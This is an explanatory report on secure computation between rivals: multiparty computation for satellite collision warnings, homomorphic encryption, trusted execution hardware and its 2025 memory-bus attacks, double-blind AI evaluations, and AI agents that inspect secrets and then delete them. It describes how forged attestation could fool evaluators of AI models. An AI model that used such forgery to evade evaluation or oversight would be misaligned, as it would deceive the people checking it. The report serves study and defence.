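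Divvi Up, a much larger system, now collects usage statistics from the Firefox browser and other software. It had processed more than 4.5 billion reports by July 2026, according to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026). Each user's device splits a measurement into two shares and sends them to servers run by different organisations. Neither organisation can read the measurement unless the two collude, and zero-knowledge proofs let the servers reject malformed data. The system is fast partly because it calculates only sums, counts and histograms rather than doing general-purpose computation. Jones and Geoghegan say the biggest barrier was finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server.

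SecureNed, a platform of the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, is closer to cooperation among rivals. *Make National Security threats visible, with data you can't see*, by its supplier Roseman Labs, says the platform gathers information about cyberattacks from more than 100 organisations. Competing security firms contributed to a review of ransomware attacks in 2023 that the supplier says relied on the platform. The centre first used it for anonymous surveys. *MPC in de Zorg*, a 2025 position paper from Z-CERT, the Dutch healthcare sector's cybersecurity organisation, reports that anonymity made participants more willing to share confidential information. Participants must approve each question, and they can require a minimum number of results before the system reveals any. Once the technology was mature, the speed of the rollout depended mostly on getting everyone to take part.

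*SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found that overhead still limits wider use, especially for protocols that withstand participants who break the rules.

### Why the auction was an easy case

*CryptDough* (2026), which presents a system for analysing secret data, considers semi-honest security reasonable inside a company, where legal agreements discourage employees from cheating. It suggests that computations between organisations may need stronger protection. Danisco and the growers were separate organisations with opposed interests, but they were subject to the same legal system. Farmers' bids were binding, and anyone who tampered with the computation would have risked a lawsuit and a business relationship that both sides depended on.

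The stakes for each farmer were small too. The traded rights averaged about 20 tons per bidder, so a stolen bid might have helped Danisco in a negotiation but would hardly have justified bribing another operator or breaking into a second server.

Everyone in the auction also wanted the result, because buyers and sellers both needed a price. The parties had agreed how to calculate it, and publishing it revealed little about any one farmer. Rivals who want to compare their military strength would first have to agree on what to compute, and the weaker side might not want anyone to learn the result.

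The Danes even had a third operator whom both sides accepted. SIMAP did the work for free, with money from a Danish research council.

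## Satellite collision warnings: computing on secret orbits

In February 2009 an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a Russian one, Cosmos 2251, leaving more than 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. According to Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions*, ground-based telescopes had suggested that the two would miss, but data from instruments on either satellite would have indicated otherwise. Operators keep such data secret because companies worry that exact positions would help competitors work out what their satellites can do, and governments worry about national security.

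Cosmos 2251 had stopped working years earlier, so only Iridium could have had such data, and it could have passed them to a tracking service without any cryptography. The problem is harder when both satellites work and their owners are rivals. Neither owner wants a crash, but each would have to show the other where its satellite is about to go. Unlike Danisco and the beet growers, the owners may answer to different governments, with no shared court to punish a leak.

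### What the calculation needs

An analyst calculates a single number, the probability of a collision, from each satellite's size, its predicted position and velocity, and the likely error in that position. A covariance matrix, a small table of numbers, describes how far off the predicted position may be in each direction.

Lage, Hörmann and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data*, describe a method that NASA and the German Aerospace Center both use. It treats the satellites as spheres, gives one of them the combined radius r, and shrinks the other to a point that carries the combined uncertainty. Satellites often pass each other within seconds, so their paths are nearly straight. The analyst can therefore look along the direction of their relative motion and work on a flat plane. The collision probability is the chance that the point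 lies inside a disc of radius r:

P = 1/(2πσ<sub>x</sub>σ<sub>z</sub>) ∬<sub>disc</sub> exp(−½[(x/σ<sub>x</sub>)² + (z/σ<sub>z</sub>)²]) dx dz

Here x and z are distances from the point's most likely position, and σ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>z</sub> are the typical errors in those two directions.

Suppose the best prediction is a direct hit, r is 5 metres, and the typical errors are 50 and 25 metres. The probability is then about 1%. If the errors were ten times as large, the probability would be only about 1 in 10,000, and an operator might ignore the prediction.

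Operators have the best data on their own satellites. *Achieving Higher-Fidelity Conjunction Analyses Using Cryptography to Improve Information Sharing*, a 2014 report by Hemenway, Welser and Baiocchi from the research organisation RAND, cites a comparison for GPS satellites in which operators' data cut the average position error by 88%. Outside trackers also can't foresee planned manoeuvres.

### The first secure calculations

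In 2010 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked teams of cryptographers to apply secure multiparty computation to satellite data. The work was part of PROCEED, a programme to speed up computing on encrypted data.

The collision formula needs division and exponentials as well as the addition and comparison of whole numbers that had been nearly enough for the sugar beet auction. Its values also range from distances of thousands of kilometres to probabilities of one in a million. Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, handled these calculations on Sharemind, a secret-sharing system from the Estonian company Cybernetica. They stored each number in a form of scientific notation and split its sign, digits and exponent separately among the servers. They concluded that the whole calculation was feasible. Cybernetica's *Estimate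 satellite collision probability on encrypted trajectories* describes the work as part of PROCEED.

As the programme was ending, Scientific American reported that a secure calculation took 90 seconds on ordinary hardware, compared with milliseconds for an unprotected one. Nobody was using the protocols in practice.

In the 2014 RAND report, researchers asked whether such protocols could become fast enough to be practical, and two of them then helped to build one. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) presents the system, in which two operators run the calculation directly with each other. It works to high precision and takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. Unlike the Danish auction, it has no outside servers that could collude. The security proof assumes that both operators follow the protocol, but the paper also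 shows how to add authentication codes that enforce honest behaviour.

### Homomorphic encryption

Two operators who compute together have to exchange messages throughout. With homomorphic encryption, they can instead leave the calculation to a server, which adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers. The results decrypt to the sums and products of the original numbers.

In a toy version, the secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, its owner adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,001, so 3 might become 3 + 20 + 5,005 = 5,028. To decrypt, the owner divides by 1,001 and reads the last digit of the remainder.

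| Step | Encrypted number | Remainder | Decrypted digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 3 | 5,028 | 23 | 3 |
| Encrypt 2 | 7,019 | 12 | 2 |
| Add them | 12,047 | 35 | 5 |
| Multiply them | 35,291,532 | 276 | 6 |
| Multiply the product by an encrypted 1 (4,025) | 142,048,416,300 | 791 | 1 (should be 6) |

The server has only the encrypted numbers. The random multiple of 10 is called noise. Without it, every encrypted zero would be an exact multiple of the key, and the server could work out the key from a few of them. But the noise grows with every step, because adding or multiplying encrypted numbers also adds or multiplies their remainders. In the last row, the remainder should be 276 × 21 = 5,796. That is larger than the key, 1,001, so dividing by the key leaves 791 and the answer is wrong.

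Real schemes use different mathematics and far larger numbers, but they have the same problem. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a remedy called bootstrapping. The server encrypts the noisy result again under a new key. It also receives a copy of the old key, encrypted under the new one, and uses this to remove the inner layer of encryption without seeing what is inside. This leaves the same number with less noise. Each round is slow because the server has to run a whole decryption on encrypted data.

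Lage and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried this on the collision formula. In their design, each pair of operators creates a joint public key and splits the secret key, so that neither can decrypt anything alone. They computed values of the formula in advance and stored them in encrypted tables. The server then only had to add, which took 0.16 seconds. The error could be as small as a millionth of 1%, which is about as accurate as the usual unencrypted method. However, the server would also have to find the right table by comparing encrypted numbers, and the test left out that step.

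Without the tables, the server had to calculate each value of the formula itself. A single value took between 6 and 41 minutes, even though the test assumed that the necessary divisions had already been done. The most accurate run took 11 minutes, and its error was almost 90 times the target. Lage and colleagues recommend an integration method that needs at least 480 values in their example. Calculating these one at a time would take more than three and a half days. The server can process many values at once, but this adds more error. They conclude that the scheme cannot yet be both fast and precise enough.

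A second 2014 report from RAND, *Ramifications of DARPA's Programming Computation on Encrypted Data Program*, compares how much computation and communication the two techniques need. The original version of fully homomorphic encryption took about a hundred trillion times as long as an ordinary calculation, and PROCEED's goal was to reduce this to ten million times. Homomorphic encryption does all the extra work on one machine, so a slow connection matters little. Multiparty computation typically needed 10,000 to 100,000 message exchanges at the time, so it suited computers with a fast link between them.

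### Faster and more precise systems

Cybernetica has since returned to the problem with ShareSat, a project funded by the European Space Agency. Valdma and Veskus (2025), in *Decade of Advancement*, say it aims to make the company's earlier prototype faster and more accurate. Three servers, which must not collude, hold shares of both orbits. They reveal only which objects are involved, the probability of a collision and the time of closest approach.

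Operators record positions at intervals, such as once a minute, so the servers have to estimate where each satellite is in between. Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, tested how accurately they can do this on secret data. A straight line between two known points missed the true position by 15 kilometres on average, because orbits curve. A curve through six points missed by 3 centimetres in position and 0.2 millimetres per second in velocity, well within the targets of 1 metre and 1 millimetre per second. Varkel did not test how the remaining errors affect the final probability.

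Each estimate takes about 16 milliseconds, and the whole process takes about seven minutes per close approach. That is longer than the 90 seconds of the PROCEED era, probably in part because the servers also have to find the moment when the satellites are closest.

Seven minutes is too long for satellites that dock with, refuel or inspect each other. They may need new instructions every 30 seconds to 5 minutes, often while out of contact with the ground. Brandon, Stillman and colleagues, in *The Final Security Frontier* (2026), tested multiparty computation on small radiation-tolerant computers, over a connection as slow as a typical radio link between satellites. Their calculation tells one satellite how to fire its thrusters to avoid the other, instead of giving a probability. It took 7.38 seconds and 299 rounds of messages. The fastest protocol combined the two techniques, using homomorphic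 encryption for the preparatory work and secret sharing for the rest.

That protocol assumes both satellites follow its rules. Protecting against a satellite that actively cheats raised the time to 965 seconds, far beyond the limit.

Even when a calculation is done honestly, its result can reveal too much. The satellite that receives the thruster command could use it to work out the other satellite's covariance matrix, so Brandon and colleagues add a small random error to the command. They consider deviations of 1% to 5% acceptable because some thrusters are no more precise than that.

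Brandon and colleagues also argue that earlier projects hid more than they needed to. Ground stations can see where a satellite is, so the main secret is the covariance matrix, which can reveal how good the owner's sensors are. This argument is convincing for satellites close enough to measure each other, but less so for warnings issued days ahead, when a planned manoeuvre may matter more than the current position. They accept that some owners want to hide where their satellites will go.

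### False inputs

None of these systems can verify that an operator has entered its real orbit. RAND compares secure computation to a trusted third party, and the protocol can't detect a false figure that an honest broker could not detect. Protection against active cheating doesn't solve this, because it only ensures that participants calculate correctly with whatever they entered.

False inputs are a fairly mild problem for satellites. An operator that enters a false orbit gets the wrong collision probability for its own satellite and may lose it. A spy could invent a satellite and use the resulting probabilities to locate someone else's, but RAND points out that the other side would notice if no real satellite matched the invented one. The spy could still explain the absence by claiming to be planning a launch. A protocol can also reject any orbit that disagrees with public tracking data.

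This check catches only lies larger than the tracking error, and operators would join because their own data are more accurate than the tracking data. Avoiding a collision uses fuel, so an operator might alter its figures slightly to exaggerate the risk, hoping that the other operator will move its satellite instead. But it would then lose its own accurate warning, which is a strong reason not to lie.

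Companies that pool information about cyberattacks have weaker reasons to be honest than satellite operators do. *Privacy-Preserving Collaboration Using Cryptography* notes that organisations now have to trust each other or a third party with such data, and that some don't collaborate at all. Secure computation could remove that obstacle, but participants could still lie. Suppose ten banks want to count how many of them a particular hacking group has breached. A breached bank that falsely enters "no" still learns how many others reported a breach, while keeping its own out of the count. The other nine defend themselves slightly worse as a result, and they can't check the bank's answer the way a telescope can check a satellite's reported orbit.

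An attacker who controlled one member could do more harm by submitting samples of its own malware to learn which ones the other members recognise. RAND describes a similar attack on a route-planning service, in which a customer submits made-up journeys until the answers reveal the secret map. Limiting the number of queries would help. Anonymity made organisations more willing to share on the Dutch SecureNed platform, but it could also make a false report harder to trace.

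Military plans are even harder to check. RAND considers allies who combine their secret war plans to avoid firing on each other. No one can observe a plan until it is carried out, so one ally could enter a fake plan to get clues about another's real one.

### What operators use instead

Many operators rely on the US military for warnings. The Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron tracks more than 40,000 objects and sends automatic warnings three times a day, according to Lage and colleagues. Operators then repeat the analysis with better data on their own satellite, but depend on outside observations for the other one. SpaceNews reports that a 2021 paper from the European Space Agency's debris office found general dissatisfaction with the quality and timeliness of tracking data, most of which came from the United States.

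Some operators give their private data to a third party they all trust. The Space Data Association, an industry group, has run a shared data centre since 2010, and its *10 Years of Change in SSA* (2020) reports that the centre was still providing collision warnings a decade later. Hemenway, Welser and Baiocchi report that by 2014 the centre was performing 300 high-accuracy analyses twice a day. One ShareSat installation, running them one at a time at seven minutes each, would complete about 200 a day.

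A trusted third party can also employ people to question figures that look odd, which is difficult when the figures are encrypted. But everyone has to accept the third party, and Hemenway, Welser and Baiocchi report that some operators refuse to share data with any outsider.

In late 2021 China told the UN secretary-general that it had moved its space station twice that year to avoid satellites belonging to Starlink, the internet network of the American company SpaceX. The United States replied that none had come close enough to endanger the station. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) suggests that China may tolerate less risk than the United States. A joint calculation on secret data could have given both governments the same probability of a collision, but they would still have needed to agree on how much risk is too much and who should move. The Carnegie Endowment lists shared thresholds and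 ways to coordinate manoeuvres among the requirements for an effective system.

RAND foresaw in 2014 that organisations would find it hard to decide whether to adopt these tools. The tools suit partners who trust each other to supply correct data but not to see it. Partners with more trust can share data openly, and those with less may not want to deal with each other at all. Many organisations also decide they can tolerate a leak, or look for a cheaper way to prevent one. Laws against sharing certain data also made no exception for encrypted data.

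Most objects in orbit are debris or dead satellites, and no operator has better data on them to contribute. Secure computation can therefore improve only the warnings that involve two working satellites. In those cases, a worried operator can often move its own satellite, which uses fuel but doesn't require a rival's cooperation.

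## Trusted hardware and the 2025 attacks on it

Satellite operators can wait seven minutes for a collision warning, but rivals who want to run an AI model on secret data need a much faster method, because the model does billions of calculations for every word it writes. Trusted execution environments, the protected areas inside some processors, work at close to normal speed. Using them requires the rivals to trust the processor and the company that made it.

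Running a language model with cryptography alone is still very slow. *Cerium* (2025), a system for homomorphic encryption, ran Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). The first token of the answer took 241 seconds on one Nvidia B200 chip and 43 seconds on eight. One chip needed 0.02 seconds without encryption, so encryption made the job about 12,000 times slower. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since processed a prompt of the same length in 25 seconds, using eight chips of an older type.

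Hardware protection adds far less overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. In well-configured systems, it slowed the models' answers by 1–3% and training by 10–13%. In poorly configured systems, it slowed answers by 30–40%. The chips still calculate at full speed, but encrypting the data and commands sent to and between them takes time. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, reports a similarly low figure.

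Trusted hardware is already in commercial use. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations used it in production and 57% said theirs were testing it.

### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to send secret test questions to a machine that belongs to an AI company. The evaluator needs to know that the questions will go into a protected area, and that the program inside won't pass them on. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how remote attestation provides this assurance:

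1. During manufacture, the maker places secret numbers in each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the chip can produce one.
2. When the protected area starts up, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the area holds in memory. It also measures the software by computing a hash of each layer before that layer runs. Changing a single character of the software would change the hash.
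3. The evaluator sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report with the hashes, the random number (which shows that the report is new) and a public key that the protected area has just created.
4. The evaluator checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the program it agreed to. Ideally, it works out the expected hashes itself by building the program from public source code.
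5. If everything matches, the evaluator encrypts its questions so that only this protected area can read them, and sends them.

The company can take the same steps before sending its model. The program then runs the test, releases the agreed result and deletes everything else. This serves the same purpose as secure multiparty computation and runs at nearly full speed.

Attestation could also make program equilibrium more practical by proving which code each player runs. Some researchers want to let AI agents bargain inside trusted hardware.

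A valid report identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the program allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could change it after the evaluator has checked the report. Both sides therefore need to read the code first, which is awkward when the code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the protected area.

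### Testing a model that the tester cannot see

Evaluators hide their test questions because a model trained on them will score higher than it should. Companies hide their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried to satisfy both sides in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Each side first published a fake version of its secret, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real one. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code. The secrets travelled over an encrypted channel to an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, and the machine shut down once it had delivered the result.

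The pilot tested how two organisations agree on a computation, but it protected no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The machine ran for 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest setting up the test and approving it. Participants asked for something simpler, like the lock icon that marks a secure website.

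Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets in August 2026. It used a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The industry group MLCommons supplied the questions, and AVERI, an independent research institute, ran the evaluation. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another evaluation with its own questions. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions.

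The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives a more cautious account. Some of Google's code was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering to remove, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly to check its hash, and Google's own service verified and signed the attestation reports. Google also owned the model and hosted the machine in its cloud. AVERI's questions were probably much safer than if it had sent them through Google's ordinary service, but their secrecy still depended partly on Google's good faith.

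### The attacks of autumn 2025

The processor encrypts data in a protected area before sending it to the memory chips. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on this path. In each, someone with physical access fits a small device between the processor and its memory.

A team at KU Leuven in Belgium built the Battering RAM device for less than 50 euros. It worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and according to The Hacker News (2025) it defeated protections from both Intel and AMD. WireTap, from a different team, also needed DDR4 but targeted only Intel. That team then extended its work to DDR5, the current type. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer attack cost under $1,000 and used second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could operate. Earlier researchers had estimated that this kind of attack would cost about $170,000.

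| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Makers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel, AMD |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel, AMD and, indirectly, Nvidia |

Nvidia is in the table because its AI chips rely on an Intel or AMD processor to verify the rest of the machine. Chuang and colleagues ran AI software without any protection and still passed Nvidia's checks by presenting a report from a different computer as their own.

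Stealing a signing key does the most damage. WireTap and TEE.fail both extracted keys that Intel's attestation system trusts. With such a key, an attacker can write a report about any program and sign it so that it passes the check against Intel's certificate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that a TEE.fail forgery full of nonsense values still received Intel's highest trust rating. An evaluator who compared the report's hashes with the expected ones would have caught this, but the forger could just as easily have copied in the correct hashes.

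The evaluator in the earlier example would then see a report that passed every check and send its questions without knowing they had gone to an ordinary computer whose owner could read them. Commitments would fail in the same way, because a state could attest that its machines were running the agreed rules while they ran something else. One compromised processor is enough to deceive anyone who accepts reports from any genuine chip of that type.

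Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) both replied that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks. AMD added that it plans no countermeasures. This is a reasonable limit for most customers, who rent machines in guarded data centres and worry mainly about hackers or a dishonest administrator.

### Fixes in 2026

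No update can repair the affected processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption through microcode, the low-level software it uses to patch chips. The weakness arose when Intel replaced a stronger encryption method, which could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, with a simpler one to protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. TU Graz's talk abstract *Past the Perimeter* (2026) reports that Battering RAM also gets past the firmware defences that chip makers introduced after an earlier attack by the same researchers.

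Users have instead started to check where a machine is and who controls it, which ordinary attestation doesn't show. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can run Google's published start-up software on a suitable machine in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre. Intel is developing a remedy called a platform ownership endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), published in July, sets out a draft of the format. On Intel's forum, the moderator Benny_Intel announced a first version of a tool for making these statements, but so far the tool only extracts the identity numbers they will contain.

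Blockchain projects had let strangers join their networks with only a valid attestation report. According to the Ritual engineer, every project that responded publicly to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

These measures help a customer who wants to confirm that Google has the machine, but they do little for rivals. If an evaluator confirms that the machine is in the AI company's building, then the party with the most to gain from seeing the evaluator's questions has physical access to them.

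According to the write-up of the 2024 pilot, the machine could stand on either side's premises because nobody needed to trust its host. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still described a system that fails only if the host and the chip maker collude. TEE.fail undermines both claims, because a host could attack an affected processor without the chip maker's help. The 2026 pilot used the Intel technology that TEE.fail breaks.

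A large company would take a considerable risk by doing this. Several employees would have to know, any of them might talk, and customers would leave if they found out. A state that wanted a rival's military secrets would have more time, more skilled staff and less to fear from whistleblowers or courts. The $1,000 price hardly matters to governments, which could have afforded the $170,000 version.

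### The chip maker as root of trust

A dishonest chip maker could issue a certificate for a key of its own and use it to sign any report, without physical access. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a leak or misuse of the maker's certification keys would break the whole system. Users also can't inspect the lowest layers of software on the chip, because Intel and AMD keep the source code secret.

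Trask and colleagues argue that this hidden layer is less worrying than it sounds because it is identical for every user, so whoever operates a machine can't alter it to target one victim. This is a good answer to fears about the operator, but not to fears about the maker or a government that can give the maker orders.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. The Ritual engineer suggests that US authorities might force a chip maker to hand over signing keys by using a national security letter, which demands records and forbids the recipient to tell anyone. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The engineer calls the idea speculative, and a power to demand records may not cover signing keys. A rival government would probably not be reassured by this legal limit, since an intelligence agency could also recruit an employee or break into the maker's systems.

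How much this matters depends on who the rivals are. Two American AI companies can both rely on Intel, because neither controls it. China would have to trust a company under American law with its secrets, and the United States would object just as strongly to a Chinese chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges facing any verification built into AI chips.

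### Several makers, guarded sites and seals

One response is to use chips from several makers at once. This makes a false result easier to catch, but it can also make a secret more likely to leak. Suppose each maker's chip has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If three machines, each with a different maker's chip, run the same program and the rivals compare the answers, a false result goes unnoticed only if all three chips are compromised, which has a 0.1% chance. But if each machine holds the whole secret, one compromised chip is enough to leak it, and the chance that at least one is compromised is about 27%.

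Secret sharing, as in the Danish auction, would reduce the risk of a leak to about 3%, because a thief would need two of the three shares. But the machines would then have to compute on shares, which would bring back much of the delay that trusted hardware was supposed to avoid.

The chances aren't independent in practice, either. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD, and both companies answer to the same government. Pairing an American chip with a Chinese one would protect better against a dishonest maker, but someone who held both machines could still attack both. If each side kept one machine and one share, the arrangement would be ordinary secure multiparty computation with some extra protection from the hardware.

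Guarding the site addresses physical attacks more directly. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, so an outsider with portable attack equipment is unlikely to reach a server. Rivals would need a site where neither side could be alone with the machine. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides secure together. They also suggest publishing the security hardware's design and scanning finished chips to check that they match the design, which would reduce the need to trust the maker. Much of this technology has yet to be built or tested.

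A shared site without an outside network connection would also make a hidden backdoor less useful, since stolen data would be hard to get out. The host country could still seize the site in a crisis, so each side would have to decide which secrets to risk leaving there.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for treaties need only be tamper-evident, meaning that a break-in leaves traces, rather than impossible to break into. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put seals on nuclear material and return to check them.

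Seals are better at protecting commitments than secrets. If two states have agreed to limit how they use their AI chips, a broken seal is a sign that the limit may no longer hold, and the other side can respond. Inspectors would need to visit often or monitor the seals remotely to find the break in time. But if a state has put a secret weapon design on a sealed machine, a broken seal reveals the theft only after the rival has the design. The risk of being caught may still deter a rival that values the agreement more than the secret.

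A chip that destroyed its own key when someone tampered with it would protect secrets better. The Ritual engineer describes research on chips that don't store a key but regenerate it from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy these variations. The research is due to take four years. Some proposals for monitoring AI data centres avoid the problem by not requiring a chip that both sides trust.

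## AI agents that inspect a secret and then delete it

An inventor who wants to sell a secret usually has to show it to buyers first, because they won't pay much for an idea they haven't seen. But once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Economists call this the disclosure paradox and trace it to work by Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow around 1960. State A faced a similar problem with its secret weapon, because it could prove its strength only by showing B how to counter the weapon.

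One proposed solution is to have an AI agent, instead of a person, inspect the secret inside trusted hardware. If the two sides don't reach a deal, the hardware deletes the secret and everything the agent learned.

### Why a human inspector can't do this

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, an English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. He showed officials his chronometer to claim a government prize, but it took forty years and the help of King George III to get his reward. A modern inventor can ask for a non-disclosure agreement, but enforcing it requires noticing that the other side has misused the idea, proving it and going to court.

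A human inspector can't credibly promise to forget what they saw, because people can't choose to erase a memory and nobody else could check whether they had. Studying a rival's design may influence even an honest engineer's later work.

A language model's weights don't change as it reads, so whatever it learns during an inspection stays in the machine's working memory. Wiping that memory removes it. The machine's owner might keep a hidden copy, so the inventor also needs remote attestation to show that the program has no way to save the secret or send it out.

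### The NDAI model

Suppose an invention is worth 1 if a buyer invests in it, but only 0.4 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the buyer can take whatever the inventor reveals without paying. So the inventor reveals nothing and the buyer doesn't invest, leaving the inventor with 0.4 and the buyer with 0.

Stephenson and colleagues propose the following mechanism:

1. The inventor learns what the invention is worth.
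2. Both sides decide whether to send agents into a trusted execution environment. If either refuses, they are back where they started.
3. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget. The inventor gives the other agent the secret, or as much of it as the hardware can safely protect.
4. The inventor's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, and they bargain. The buyer's agent offers a price or walks away, and the inventor's agent checks that the price is fair.
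5. If both accept, the hardware releases the secret to the buyer and the money to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything.

The agents use Nash bargaining, a standard rule that here gives each side what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the gain from making one. The gain is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the inventor gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and the buyer gets 0.3. More generally, an inventor who could earn a fraction a of the invention's value without a deal gets a share of (1 + a)/2.

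This is a form of conditional disclosure, because the buyer receives the secret only if they pay for it. The inventor could offer zero-knowledge proofs instead, but the buyer would have to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, but the product is an elephant. An agent that can see the whole invention wouldn't make this mistake.

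### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Stephenson and colleagues guard against dishonest hardware providers by using secret sharing to split the secret among machines from several providers, so that at least k providers must work together to recover it.

Suppose k providers collude to steal a secret worth v and divide the proceeds equally. Each has an independent chance p of being caught, and if one is caught, all of them pay a penalty C. They all escape with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so collusion doesn't pay as long as

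(1 − p)<sup>k</sup> × v/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>] × C.

Rearranging this gives the most valuable secret that is safe:

v ≤ k[1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>]/(1 − p)<sup>k</sup> × C.

If k is 3 and each provider has a 50% chance of being caught, the limit is 21 times the penalty. If the chance is 10%, the limit falls to about 1.1 times the penalty. If providers are never caught, the limit is zero and no secret is safe.

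The paper's first inequality doesn't lead to this formula. It uses p<sup>k</sup> as the chance of detection, as if the group were exposed only when every member is caught. With k at 3 and p at 50%, the limit would then be 0.43C instead of 21C. The final formula is more plausible, since one exposed member would probably give away the others.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate that the hardware could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. They assume that there are five providers, that any three can recover the secret, and that each provider caught would face a penalty of $7.5 billion, mostly from lost business. They put each provider's chance of being caught on its own at 0.5%, but assume that conspiracies attract extra attention, which raises the group's chance to 4.4%. Without that last assumption, the estimate would be about $340 million.

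Even this may be too optimistic for rivals. Forged attestation reports could bring p close to zero for whoever hosts the machine, and losing cloud customers wouldn't deter a state. The agent also has to read the whole invention. Unless it computes directly on the shares, which is slow, one machine has to recombine them, and a thief then needs to attack only that machine.

### Agents that make mistakes

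Real agents might misjudge the price. In the paper's model, the buyer's agent makes random errors that average zero. If it offers too little, the inventor's agent walks away, so half of all deals fail. If it offers too much, the budget limits the loss.

In the paper's example, inventions are worth anything from 0 to 1 and the inventor's share is 60%. Without a budget limit, the buyer stops gaining on average once errors can reach 0.4 in either direction; with a limit, that threshold rises to 0.6. A budget limit helps less when the inventor's share is 70%, as in the earlier example. The threshold is then 0.30 without a limit and about 0.36 with one.

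An agent might also be too cautious to share the secret. Stephenson and colleagues predict that inventors will tell their agents to reveal everything, since the hardware removes the risk. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested this by having ten language models each act as the seller's agent for ten inventions. Another model scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

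| What the prompt told the agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a trusted execution environment | 0.30 |
| It is in one, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in one, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It is in one, but the check failed | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim increased disclosure by almost half. Proof added very little on average, but after a successful check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed far more and GPT-4o far less. In an earlier trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in a protected setting.

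The agents in the main test weren't running in trusted hardware, and the check returned only "true" or "false". An inventor could also avoid part of the problem by verifying the attestation before handing over the secret, instead of leaving that to the agent.

### Forgetting as a commitment device

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study what else players could do if they could prove they had forgotten something. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, and assume that everyone can see when a player takes it. Afterwards, the player can no longer tell apart situations that differ only in the forgotten information.

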